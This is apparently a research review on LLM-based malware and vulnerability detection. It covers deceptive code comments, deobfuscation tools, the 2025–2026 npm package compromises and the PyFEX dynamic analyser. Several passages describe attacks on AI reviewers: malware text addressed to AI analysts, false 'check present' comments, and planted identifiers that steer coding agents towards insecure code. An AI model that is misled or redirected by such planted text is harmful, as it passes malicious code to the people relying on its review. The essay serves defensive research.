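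*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used harder material, real C and C++ functions from before and after a security repair. Without help, DeepSeek Chat found 45% of the flaws, compared with 89% of those in Thornton's study, though the model version behind that name may have changed between the studies. Giving the model correct notes from an analyser improved its accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance.

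Comments falsely claiming that the code contained a necessary check lowered detection by up to 19 points, compared with true comments about the same operations. Comments falsely claiming that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for a check when told it is missing, and finds it, but is more likely to stop looking when told the check is there.

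When asked to check each claim separately, DeepSeek Chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Showing it the refuted claims before the review raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model improved less, and its improvement could be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify initially looked more effective, with a gain of 18 points, but on new functions detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could also be due to chance.

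A reassuring comment is much like a false assurance from an analyser, so these results make me doubt that the robustness Thornton found would hold on harder code. They also suggest passing an analyser's warnings to a reviewer but checking its assurances before passing them on.

### What deleting comments costs

Thornton advises against comment stripping because it "hurts weaker models" by removing context they depend on. The main evidence is that DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. But stripping a program's comments produces the same code as the version that never had any, so this fall is the reverse of the earlier rise from 89% to 93%, and Thornton had called that rise non-significant. Sonar Pro also lost a point, but it is not a weak model, since it had the highest detection rate without comments. The defence test left out the three open models, which were much weaker.

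The general explanation is still plausible, since accurate comments contain useful information. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained without comments produced an exactly correct repair for 5.57% of bugs when the code had no comments and 7.90% when it did. Deleting comments also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by ten points in the crash-writing test by Zhu and colleagues. Even a misleading comment could help by accident, because a comment saying the code lacks a particular flaw may draw the model's attention to that flaw.

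In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, Rahman, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger effect on programs that transfer assets between blockchains. Restoring the original comments raised the share of correct diagnoses from 24% to 60%. Most of the improvement came where the comments described the missing check or gave clues to it. For the one flaw that no comment described, correct diagnoses fell from 30 to 20 out of 600 with the comments restored. The comments therefore supplied much of the answer, and the 24% is a better guide to how well the models analysed the code.

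Whether to strip comments depends on who wrote them. A company reviewing its own programmers' work would lose a lot of honest explanation by removing them. In a file from an unknown source, the comments are only as trustworthy as the person who uploaded it, and Cloudflare recommends removing them before analysis. Dual-pass analysis keeps the information in the comments but costs twice as much.

### Why the results differ for malicious scripts

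Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) and ESET (2026) both reported real malware containing text aimed at AI analysts. When Cloudflare added reassuring comments to known malicious scripts, detection fell under some conditions, but some models became more likely to flag the scripts.

The difference in tasks may partly explain the disagreement with Thornton. A security flaw is usually visible in particular lines, so a model can compare a comment with the code it describes. Cloudflare asked for a verdict on the whole script. That verdict depends on the script's purpose, and a false claim about purpose is harder to refute from the code.

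Thornton's programs were short and artificial, with one flaw each, while Cloudflare used 100 scripts that it had already blocked on its network, mostly phishing pages and traffic relays. Cloudflare also added text addressed directly to the model, so its results are mainly evidence about prompt injection and less about comments that misdescribe code.

Part of the fall in detection may not come from the comments. Cloudflare's most striking comparison is between groups with different mixtures of scripts, and the group with the lowest detection probably contained more scripts that models had trouble with anyway. Thornton avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same program. Neither test included harmless code.

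A comment can also stop a review without changing the model's assessment of the code, by making the model refuse to answer or return output the scanner can't use. ESET recommends running further checks when an answer is missing and never relying on one model alone to declare a file safe.

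## Restoring readable code before analysis

One of the two main defences against obfuscation is to clean the code with a separate program before the model analyses it. The other, adversarial training, changes the model. Cleaning works well when the obfuscated code still contains the hidden information. When the obfuscator has destroyed that information, the cleaning program can only guess at it, and a bad guess may harm the analysis more than the obfuscation did.

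### What a tool can undo exactly

| What the obfuscator did | Can a tool undo it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Disrupted the formatting | Yes, a parser and a formatter can give any program a standard layout |
| Wrote `3 - 2` in place of `1` | Yes, by doing the arithmetic |
| Encoded a text string | Yes, if the program contains everything it needs to decode the string |
| Added dead code | Sometimes; code behind `if (1 === 0)` clearly never runs, but no method can settle every condition |
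| Deleted comments | No |
| Replaced names | No |

Encoded strings are the most valuable part of the code for a malware analyst to restore. A script that sends passwords to a server has to produce the server's address at some point, so a tool can get the address by running the script's own decoding routine. This fails if the script receives the decoding key from outside while it runs.

When obfuscation removes the original names from code, a tool can only guess at them, because there is nothing left to decode. Without its names, the tax function from the first section could be about prices or bank deposits.

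Deobfuscation tools can recover the names of browser and operating-system functions, because an attacker's code has to use the real names when it runs. In JavaScript, for example, an obfuscator can write `chrome.cookies` as `chrome["cookies"]` and then encode the string `"cookies"`. A tool that decodes the string gets the real name back.

### How CASCADE divides the work

Google first described CASCADE, its JavaScript deobfuscator, in July 2025. It restores strings hidden with Obfuscator.io, which malware writers use more than any other JavaScript obfuscator, according to Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*. Obfuscator.io moves a program's strings into a table and replaces each one with a call that looks it up. In a simplified example from the paper, `console.log('Hello World!')` becomes:

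```javascript
console[getString(438)](getString(442));
```

The function `getString` subtracts 437 from the number it receives, so these two calls fetch the entries at positions 1 and 5. But the table starts in the wrong order, with `log` at position 8 and `Hello World!` at position 12. When the program starts, another function moves entries from the front of the table to the back until a calculation on the contents gives the expected result. Here that takes seven moves. After only six, position 1 would hold a filler string.

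The paper uses the term *prelude functions* for the three functions that hold the table, reorder it and look up its entries. CASCADE restores the strings in five steps:

1. A filter picks out files that look like Obfuscator.io's output, so the language model doesn't have to process most of the millions of files that arrive each day.
2. CASCADE numbers the program's top-level statements and sends them to Gemini with descriptions and examples of the prelude functions. Gemini returns the numbers of the three statements that match.
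3. CASCADE checks that these three functions depend on one another in the expected way and on nothing else in the file. If they don't, it discards Gemini's answer.
4. It runs the three functions in a sealed environment, which puts the table in order and makes every string available.
5. A compiler component called JSIR goes through the rest of the program, works out each lookup and writes the string in its place. It also follows lookups that pass through extra variables or wrapper functions.

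Gemini only recognises patterns and never writes any of the restored code. Earlier tools recognised the same patterns with fixed rules, which broke easily. Changing `while (!![])` to the equivalent `while (!false)` was enough to defeat one of them. A language model handles such variations better.

The later steps need exact calculation, often hundreds of times in one file, and one mistake can reverse a condition. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a program to deobfuscate that printed "world hello". Its answer was "hello world", although its reasoning contained the correct order. Three statement numbers are also much easier to check than a rewritten program, and a fast, cheap model is good enough to produce them.

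*JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) tested the alternative of having a language model do all the deobfuscation. Six models from 2024 or earlier cleaned obfuscated JavaScript programs, which were then run. On average, 37.4% of the cleaned programs failed. GPT-4o did much better, with 93.4% of its programs passing, compared with about 84% for each of two rule-based tools. Those tools handled six of the seven kinds of obfuscation almost perfectly but failed on the seventh, self-defending code.

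On malware, the models' average pass rate was only 15%, while the two tools stayed at 84% and 86%. GPT-4o's pass rate was 7.7%, largely because it refused many requests. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but if a model refuses, the scanner gets no cleaned code.

### What CASCADE's success rates measure

Jiang and colleagues ran about 2,900 ordinary JavaScript files through Obfuscator.io at four strengths, then asked Gemini to find the prelude functions in the resulting files. Gemini returned an answer for 99.28% of the files, and 99.56% of those answers were correct, for an overall success rate of 98.8%. It did worst at the highest strength, where some files were too long for it.

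The paper also reports a 98.93% success rate for restoring strings, with an average of 945 strings and 2.3 seconds per file. "Success" means only that CASCADE finished within 60 seconds without crashing. At the highest strength, 2,857 files counted as successes, but Gemini had correctly found the prelude functions in only 2,825, so 98.93% can't be the success rate of the whole process. When Gemini finds those functions correctly, the restored strings are probably right because the program's own code produces them, but the paper doesn't report comparing them with the originals.

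Google uses CASCADE to look for malicious JavaScript on its platforms, but Jiang and colleagues give no figures on whether it improves detection. CASCADE reverses only one technique of one obfuscator and leaves flattened control flow, dead code and meaningless variable names unchanged.

### A broader tool that also guesses names

In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues presented JSimplifier, a tool for restoring obfuscated JavaScript. It repairs malformed code, then analyses the syntax tree and runs selected fragments in a sealed environment. Finally, a language model chooses new names. In a test that applied 20 obfuscation techniques to a short script, JSimplifier reversed all of them. Without the language model, it reversed 19, all except the replacement of names.

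The paper's figure of 100% correctness means the output was always valid JavaScript. When the researchers compared behaviour, only 83 of 100 harmless scripts still did the same thing after obfuscation and cleaning. They attribute most of the failures to the language model's renaming.

Their worked example suggests a different cause. The obfuscated script calls a function with the number 0 to fetch the word `filter` from a list. In the cleaned script, that call is replaced by a direct lookup at position `idx`, but `idx` isn't defined there. It looks as if the tool copied the function's contents into place without replacing `idx` with 0. That would be a fault in the rule-based part, and it would break the script whatever the variables were called. Rule-based rewriting needs testing too, because its rules can be wrong.

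Zhou and colleagues also report that 12% of the new names were hallucinated, meaning they differed from what a reviewer expected. Their example is `iterationController` for a loop counter called `i`, which is long-winded but not false. The 12% therefore doesn't measure how many names would mislead a reader.

JSimplifier reduced code length, measured by the number of operators and operands, by 88.2% on a benchmark but by only 5.66% on 1,000 real malicious scripts. Renaming identifiers raised the average processing time from 9 to 87 seconds. In a trial with nine people, the three with intermediate experience worked 48% faster with JSimplifier's output than with the obfuscated code. The three experts scored 1.5% higher with JSimplifier's output than with the obfuscated code, but 4.5% lower than with an older tool.

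### Does cleaning improve a malware verdict?

In *Breaking Obfuscation*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a DeepSeek model to clean heavily obfuscated scripts by decoding strings, choosing descriptive names and simplifying the control flow. The F1 scores of all six malware classifiers in the study then rose by 2 to 6 points on both collections of scripts. CodeBERT's score on the first collection, for example, rose from 85.5 to 89.8. One classifier caught slightly less malware than before, but its precision rose by more than its recall fell.

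These gains may be overstated. The process kept only scripts that the DeepSeek model had cleaned successfully, so the results leave out the damage from failed attempts. It also cleaned only scripts above an obfuscation threshold. If most of those were malicious, the classifiers could have learned to recognise the model's tidy style, much as Ren and colleagues' detectors learned to recognise an obfuscator. Passing every script, malicious or harmless, through the cleaner would remove that clue.

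### When restoration costs more than it recovers

Wen, Guo and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*. They had seven code models translate programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, with 164 problems in each setting. They used five protection methods:

- numbered placeholder names
- random names
- dead branches
- removal of comments and formatting
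- CodeCipher, which learns changes that confuse language models

Each model translated the original code, the obfuscated code, and the obfuscated code after the model had tried to restore it. A translation counted as correct only if it passed its tests. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Original | Obfuscated | Restored | Rescue rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
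| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 69.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 60.7 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 27.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 32.6 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 95.2 |

Obfuscation lowered GPT-4.1's score by 2.9 points, and trying to undo it lowered the score by another 3.2. Six of the seven models did worse on restored code than on obfuscated code.

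The last two columns cover only programs that the model translated correctly from the original code. The *rescue rate* is the share of its incorrect translations of obfuscated code that restoration corrected. The *degradation rate* is the share of its correct translations of obfuscated code that restoration made wrong.

Wen and colleagues subtract one rate from the other and describe GPT-4.1's net effect as strongly positive, at 61.4 points. But its total score fell. The two rates are percentages of different groups, and the group that restoration can harm is usually much larger. Suppose a model translates 100 original programs correctly and gets 10 of them wrong after obfuscation. Restoration then has a rescue rate of 70% and a degradation rate of 10%:

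| Result on obfuscated code | Programs | Correct after restoration | Wrong after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Correct | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 12 |

Restoration rescues most of the failures, yet the total falls from 90 to 88. If f is the share of programs that obfuscation breaks, r the rescue rate and d the degradation rate, restoration helps only when

r·f > d·(1 − f), or f > d / (r + d)

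At these rates, restoration gives a net gain only if obfuscation breaks more than 12.5% of the programs. If obfuscation broke 30 of the 100, restoration would fix 21 of them and break 7 of the others, raising the number of correct results from 70 to 84. Restoration is therefore most useful against obfuscation that breaks many programs, provided that it still works on that obfuscation.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 mistranslated a binary search after renaming had turned `low`, `high` and `mid` into `a`, `b` and `c`, but translated it correctly once restoration had brought the names back. In another, restoration changed a loop so that it stopped one item too early.

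The experiment tested translation and, in less detail, code completion, so it doesn't show that cleaning is a bad idea for malware detection. One wrong loop limit makes a translation fail, but it probably wouldn't change a judgement about whether a script steals passwords. The same model also did both the cleaning and the task, even if it handled obfuscated code poorly. A stronger model or a separate cleaning tool might restore more programs correctly and damage fewer. None of the five obfuscation methods encoded strings or flattened control flow, so the results are weak evidence about tools like CASCADE.

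Wen and colleagues suggest trying the obfuscated code first and restoring it only if the result fails a check. That suits translation, where tests can reveal a mistake, but a malware scanner has no such test for its verdicts. It could analyse both versions and keep the more suspicious verdict, but this would cause extra false alarms, as Thornton's dual-pass analysis does.

### Guessed names and neutral names

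Suppose a malicious script collects documents and sends them to a server, and the cleaning model names its main function `uploadBackup`. The name fits the code, but the model that analyses the cleaned script may treat it as evidence of the programmer's purpose, even though it is only the cleaning model's prediction.

The cleaner can also pass on names that an attacker planted, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with misleading names in one condition of *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*. In *NameTrap* (2026), deliberately chosen names steered six coding agents towards insecure code 31.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

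A safer option for a classifier is to replace every name the programmer could choose with a neutral placeholder. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` in its experiments because they remove the original names' descriptions of the code without adding false ones. Two programs that differed only in the replaced names become identical, so renaming alone can't change a deterministic classifier's answer.

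The placeholders have to be consistent, which is hard to ensure. If a tool numbers variables in order of appearance, an attacker can shift every number by adding an unused variable at the top. Removing dead code first would help. The tool must also leave the names of system and library functions unchanged, because the detector needs them as evidence.

Neutral renaming discards accurate names along with misleading ones. Le, Pham and colleagues found that summaries of whole classes got much worse without names. *CLARC* (2026), a test of code search in C and C++, likewise found that every model it evaluated did substantially worse when names were anonymised.

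How much neutral renaming hurts performance seems to depend on the task. One of Wen and colleagues' protection methods was neutral renaming, with names such as `v0` and `v1`. On Java programs, the seven models averaged 58.2% with these names and 54.1% with the originals. Translating code requires knowing what it does but not what it's for. Classifying malware requires some idea of the code's purpose, but much of that can come from system functions and decoded strings, which neutral renaming doesn't change.

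Replacing identifiers with neutral placeholders protects only against changes to names, which is why it did not protect Srikant and colleagues' summariser. A classifier trained on ordinary code would also need retraining, because it would rarely have seen programs full of numbered names.

Human analysts still benefit from descriptive names. A tool could give them a copy with guessed names, marked as guesses, and send the classifier the version with neutral names.

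## The npm package compromises of 2025 and 2026

A model that resists obfuscation is useful only if it reads the file that contains the malicious code and someone acts on its verdict in time. Both were problems in a series of attacks on npm packages. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which AWS published in July 2026, links four compromised packages to one group that steals money for North Korea. Microsoft calls the group Sapphire Sleet.

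By this account, the group began in March 2025 by adding a malicious file to typo-crypto, a little-used package. The file had almost the same name as a well-known library and did nothing until it received a particular input, then downloaded a second program suited to the victim's operating system. AWS considers this a rehearsal because few people downloaded the package. In September 2025 the group put malicious code into debug and chalk, two small utilities that much JavaScript software depends on. In March 2026 it compromised axios, a package with more than 100 million weekly downloads that programs use to exchange data with web servers.

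AWS has only medium confidence in the attribution, which it bases on shared servers, methods and code. The evidence is strongest for axios because others reached the same conclusion independently. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, identified the malware as a new version of a program that a North Korean group had used before. Microsoft (2026) traced the servers to Sapphire Sleet. The public evidence for debug and chalk is weaker. AWS has not published the code it believes the group reused. It also lists scripts that run on installation among the shared methods, but according to published descriptions, the debug and chalk malware runs in the browsers of people who visit affected websites.

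### How the code got in and spread

Attackers compromised debug, chalk and axios by deceiving a maintainer of each package, someone with the right to publish new versions. (AWS first said this about all four packages, and MeriTalk repeated it, but AWS corrected its post in August to leave out typo-crypto.) The maintainer of debug and chalk received an email that led to a fake npm login page. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that he entered a one-time security code there and that the attackers then altered at least 18 packages.

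The attackers who compromised axios spent about two weeks deceiving its maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and fake staff profiles. They then held a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the "missing item", which gave them control of the machine and his npm account.

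Automatic updates spread the malicious versions. A JavaScript project usually lists a range of acceptable versions for each package it needs, such as 1.14.0 or any later 1.x release. The next installation fetches the newest version in that range, so a project can install a malicious version without anyone choosing it.

*Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the best measure of how fast the malicious code spread. Before the attack, Wiz found at least one of the targeted packages in 99% of cloud environments. Within about two hours, the malicious versions of debug, chalk and the other packages had reached at least 10% of environments. That figure counts every environment where Wiz found the code, whether or not any money was stolen. A theft could happen only if a visitor's browser loaded the code and the visitor then sent cryptocurrency. The code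 replaced the recipient's address with a similar-looking one belonging to the attackers. Wiz reports that the thefts were minimal and that the main harm was the many hours companies spent checking their systems.

Fixed version numbers probably protected many projects. Aikido, the security company that first detected the attack, cites an estimate of 2.6 million downloads of the malicious versions. The affected packages together have about 2.6 billion downloads a week, or an average of 31 million every two hours, so roughly one download in twelve was malicious. Many of the others presumably came from projects that had pinned an older version.

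The axios malware was potentially more harmful because it gave the attackers control of programmers' computers, which often hold passwords and access keys. But Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) found serious bugs in it. The Windows version never started its main routine, and the Linux version sent a list of files and then crashed in environments where automated builds usually run.

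### How much time obfuscation bought

The attackers obfuscated their code in both large attacks. The times below are in UTC and come from Wiz, the axios maintainer's account and Check Point (2025).

| | debug and chalk | axios |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious version published | 13:16 | 00:21 |
| First detection | 13:21 | about 01:00 |
| End of main exposure | about 15:15 | 03:15 |
| Share of exposure before detection | 4% | 22% |

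Obfuscation may have delayed detection, but by no more than five minutes for debug and chalk and about 39 minutes for axios. Most of the exposure came afterwards, while people confirmed the problem, warned others and got the packages removed. The axios attackers used the maintainer's account to delete reports of the compromise, and a colleague who tried to help lacked the permissions to lock them out. A more robust classifier would have made little difference unless npm had used it to hold back new versions before anyone could install them.

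Datadog found that the first malicious version of axios had the same source code as the version before, so a model that read only that code would have found nothing wrong. The attackers had only added a new dependency, which contained the obfuscated script. The publishing record held clearer signs of the attack, since an automated system had published the previous version, while the malicious one came directly from the maintainer's account, which now had a different email address.

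Microsoft (2026) used the same kind of clue to discover a later attack by Sapphire Sleet, which hit more than 140 packages of the Mastra project in June 2026. Publishing records can also mislead. In August, attackers used the project's own automated system to publish malicious versions of packages with about 515 million weekly downloads. Raj (2026) reports that these versions had valid signatures and proof of origin.

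Malware in obscure packages can last much longer. Amazon found the malicious file in typo-crypto only while investigating the axios attack, at least a year after the group had added it. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A better classifier might help more with such packages, since fewer people watch them. A rule that ignores releases less than three days old, as PyPI recommends, would have kept out the malicious versions of debug, chalk and axios, but it does not stop malware that stays unnoticed for months.

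### Fluent code as cover

AWS argues that language models are removing the signs that used to expose many malicious packages, such as broken English, thin documentation and functions copied from earlier malware. An attacker can now generate thousands of lines of fluent, well-commented code around a few malicious ones, along with documentation and a plausible change history. The attacker can also have a model rename and restructure each copy so that no fixed pattern matches them all.

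If this is right, readability can itself mislead a classifier. A classifier trained on clumsy malware may learn to treat clear names and helpful comments as signs of benign code. Replacing the names with neutral ones would leave the documentation and tidy structure, which would still make the code look benign.

AWS gives no figures or examples to support this claim, and it has a commercial interest in making it. Amazon sells a scanner, Amazon Inspector, whose team contributed to the research. At the press briefing, an Amazon executive argued that security teams need "AI-driven capabilities" of their own. SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet* includes comments from two outside specialists, but neither confirms that attackers use generated code in this way. One argues that individual companies can't solve the problem and that package managers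 have to.

There is independent support for one part of the argument, the copying. Wang and colleagues, who built PyFEX, started with 10,920 Python packages that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. They removed 112 that were harmless and then kept one package from each group with the same pattern of function calls, which left 2,961. So nearly three-quarters of the malicious packages were near-copies of others, often with only the variable names changed. Defenders who recognise one copy can find the rest, and they would lose that advantage if attackers had every copy rewritten. (Known malware may overstate the amount of copying, since near-copies are easier to find.)

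Published accounts of the four compromises don't attribute any of the malicious code to a language model. The attackers could get fluent code by copying real libraries. The package they added to axios was a clone of crypto-js, a legitimate encryption library, with an obfuscated script added. For the Mastra attack, they cloned a popular date library and published a harmless version about 18 hours before the malicious one. Generated code would be harder to trace to an original than a clone, but attackers don't need it to make a package look legitimate.

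Earlier findings also complicate AWS's account. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that most malicious npm packages used no evasion technique at all, and Microsoft's analysts recognised generated phishing code partly by its long-winded names. AWS may well be describing where attacks are heading, but no one has measured whether fluent code already gets more malware past reviewers. Researchers could test this by wrapping the same malicious function in clumsy code and in fluent code, then comparing how often a detector catches each. AWS also expects attackers to address instructions to AI reviewers, which is a separate problem from readable code.

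### When one package's source is not enough

AWS has seen attackers split one attack across several packages, each of which looks ordinary on its own. One package stores encrypted data that looks like a settings file, another contains the code to decrypt it, and a third, often published later, fetches the result and runs it.

Robustness to renaming doesn't help a model that analyses only one of these packages. Suppose a package contains only a decryption routine. Its source is the same whether another package uses it to read harmless settings or to unlock a password stealer, so a deterministic classifier that analyses only this package must give the same verdict in both cases. If it flags the package, it will also flag harmless packages with the same routine, but otherwise it will miss the attack. A scanner could instead analyse all the packages that a project installs together, but it would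 still miss any part that the attacker hadn't published yet.

Encryption causes a similar problem when the key is not in the file. CASCADE can restore hidden strings because the obfuscated file contains everything needed to decode them. In the newer attacks that AWS describes, the program gets the key from a server, receives it as a licence key or derives it from details of the victim's computer. Without the key, an analyst or a model can determine little about well-encrypted data beyond its length.

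Some packages fetch their malicious program from a server, so the package itself contains no malicious program to decrypt. The attacker can leave something harmless on the server until enough people have installed the package. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in July 2026 in which a script fetched its main program from a public file-sharing network as soon as another program loaded the package, so blocking scripts from running on installation did not protect programmers.

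A model can still detect that a package downloads something, decrypts it and runs it. This behaviour is suspicious, but licence-checking software can behave similarly, so a strict rule against it would cause false alarms. The axios attack was easier to analyse than the worst case because, although its main program came from a server, the obfuscated script contained its own decoding key. Datadog published the decoded script the same day.

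### Running the code with PyFEX

The alternative is dynamic analysis, but running a package often isn't enough. AWS describes malware that checks for signs of a real programmer's computer, such as a realistic username or a history of recent files, and does nothing if it doesn't find them. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 59% of the malicious packages either checked the environment they were running in or hid their code in functions that an ordinary test wouldn't run.

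PyFEX gets past such checks by copying the running process at each condition and running both branches. Code like the file in typo-crypto, which waited for a particular input, couldn't stay hidden this way if it were written in Python. The number of copies could double at every condition, so ten in a row could produce 1,024. PyFEX merges the copies where the branches rejoin, which reduced the average from 955 processes per package to 44.

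It also calls functions that the rest of the package has not called, because 19% of the malicious packages activated only when a programmer used a specific function. These calls increased the number of executed statements by 47%.

PyFEX's stand-in objects for failed steps also record where the missing data should have come from. Suppose a program tries to steal a login token from a file that doesn't exist on the test machine. The stand-in carries the label "contents of the token file" through later steps, so if the program sends the stand-in to a server, the record shows an attempt to send the token there. The language model GPT-4.1-mini judges the record.

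Wang and colleagues compared this system with others on the 2,961 malicious packages and an equal number of popular harmless ones. Package Analysis is an open-source tool that reads packages and runs them in a sealed environment. The figures are percentages.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PyFEX with GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| MalGuard | 94.7 | 89.5 |
| Package Analysis with GPT-5, reading and running | 93.6 | 83.8 |
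| GuardDog | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| Package Analysis with GPT-5, running only | 50.0 | 45.2 |

The last row shows that running code doesn't always detect malware better than reading it. A precision of 50% is no better than guessing when half the packages are malicious.

PyFEX's scores may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues found the 112 mislabelled packages by examining cases where PyFEX disagreed with the label, and the collection's maintainers confirmed the errors. But this method wouldn't find a harmless package labelled malicious if PyFEX had also classified it as malicious.

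The live trial on PyPI is a better test of false alarms. Of 50,427 packages, PyFEX flagged 212 malicious ones and ten harmless ones, for a precision of 95% and a false positive rate of about 0.02%. That rate is far below Montaruli and colleagues' usual 1%, but twice what PyPI's administrators consider too high. In eight of the ten false alarms, the language model's written reasoning was correct but its final verdict contradicted it. The trial doesn't give a recall figure, but PyFEX missed some packages that PyPI removed, including tools that test large numbers of Instagram or AWS account names to see which exist.

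An analysis takes about 75 seconds on average, so processing the packages in the 90-day trial one at a time on one machine would take about 44 days. The analysis is slow compared with a classifier that takes a fraction of a second, but fast enough to be useful during a three-hour attack.

PyFEX works only on Python, so it couldn't have analysed any of the four npm packages. It records calls to components written in languages such as C, but can't follow the code inside them. It can force a program past a check on the local machine, but it can't make an attacker's server send the real malware or a missing key. AWS reports that some servers send a harmless file to anyone who doesn't look like a victim. In those cases, PyFEX can show that the program would run whatever it received, but not what a victim would have received. Wang and colleagues consider missing keys rare, whereas AWS says they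 are becoming more common but gives no figures. How much malware PyFEX can't fully analyse depends largely on which of them is right.
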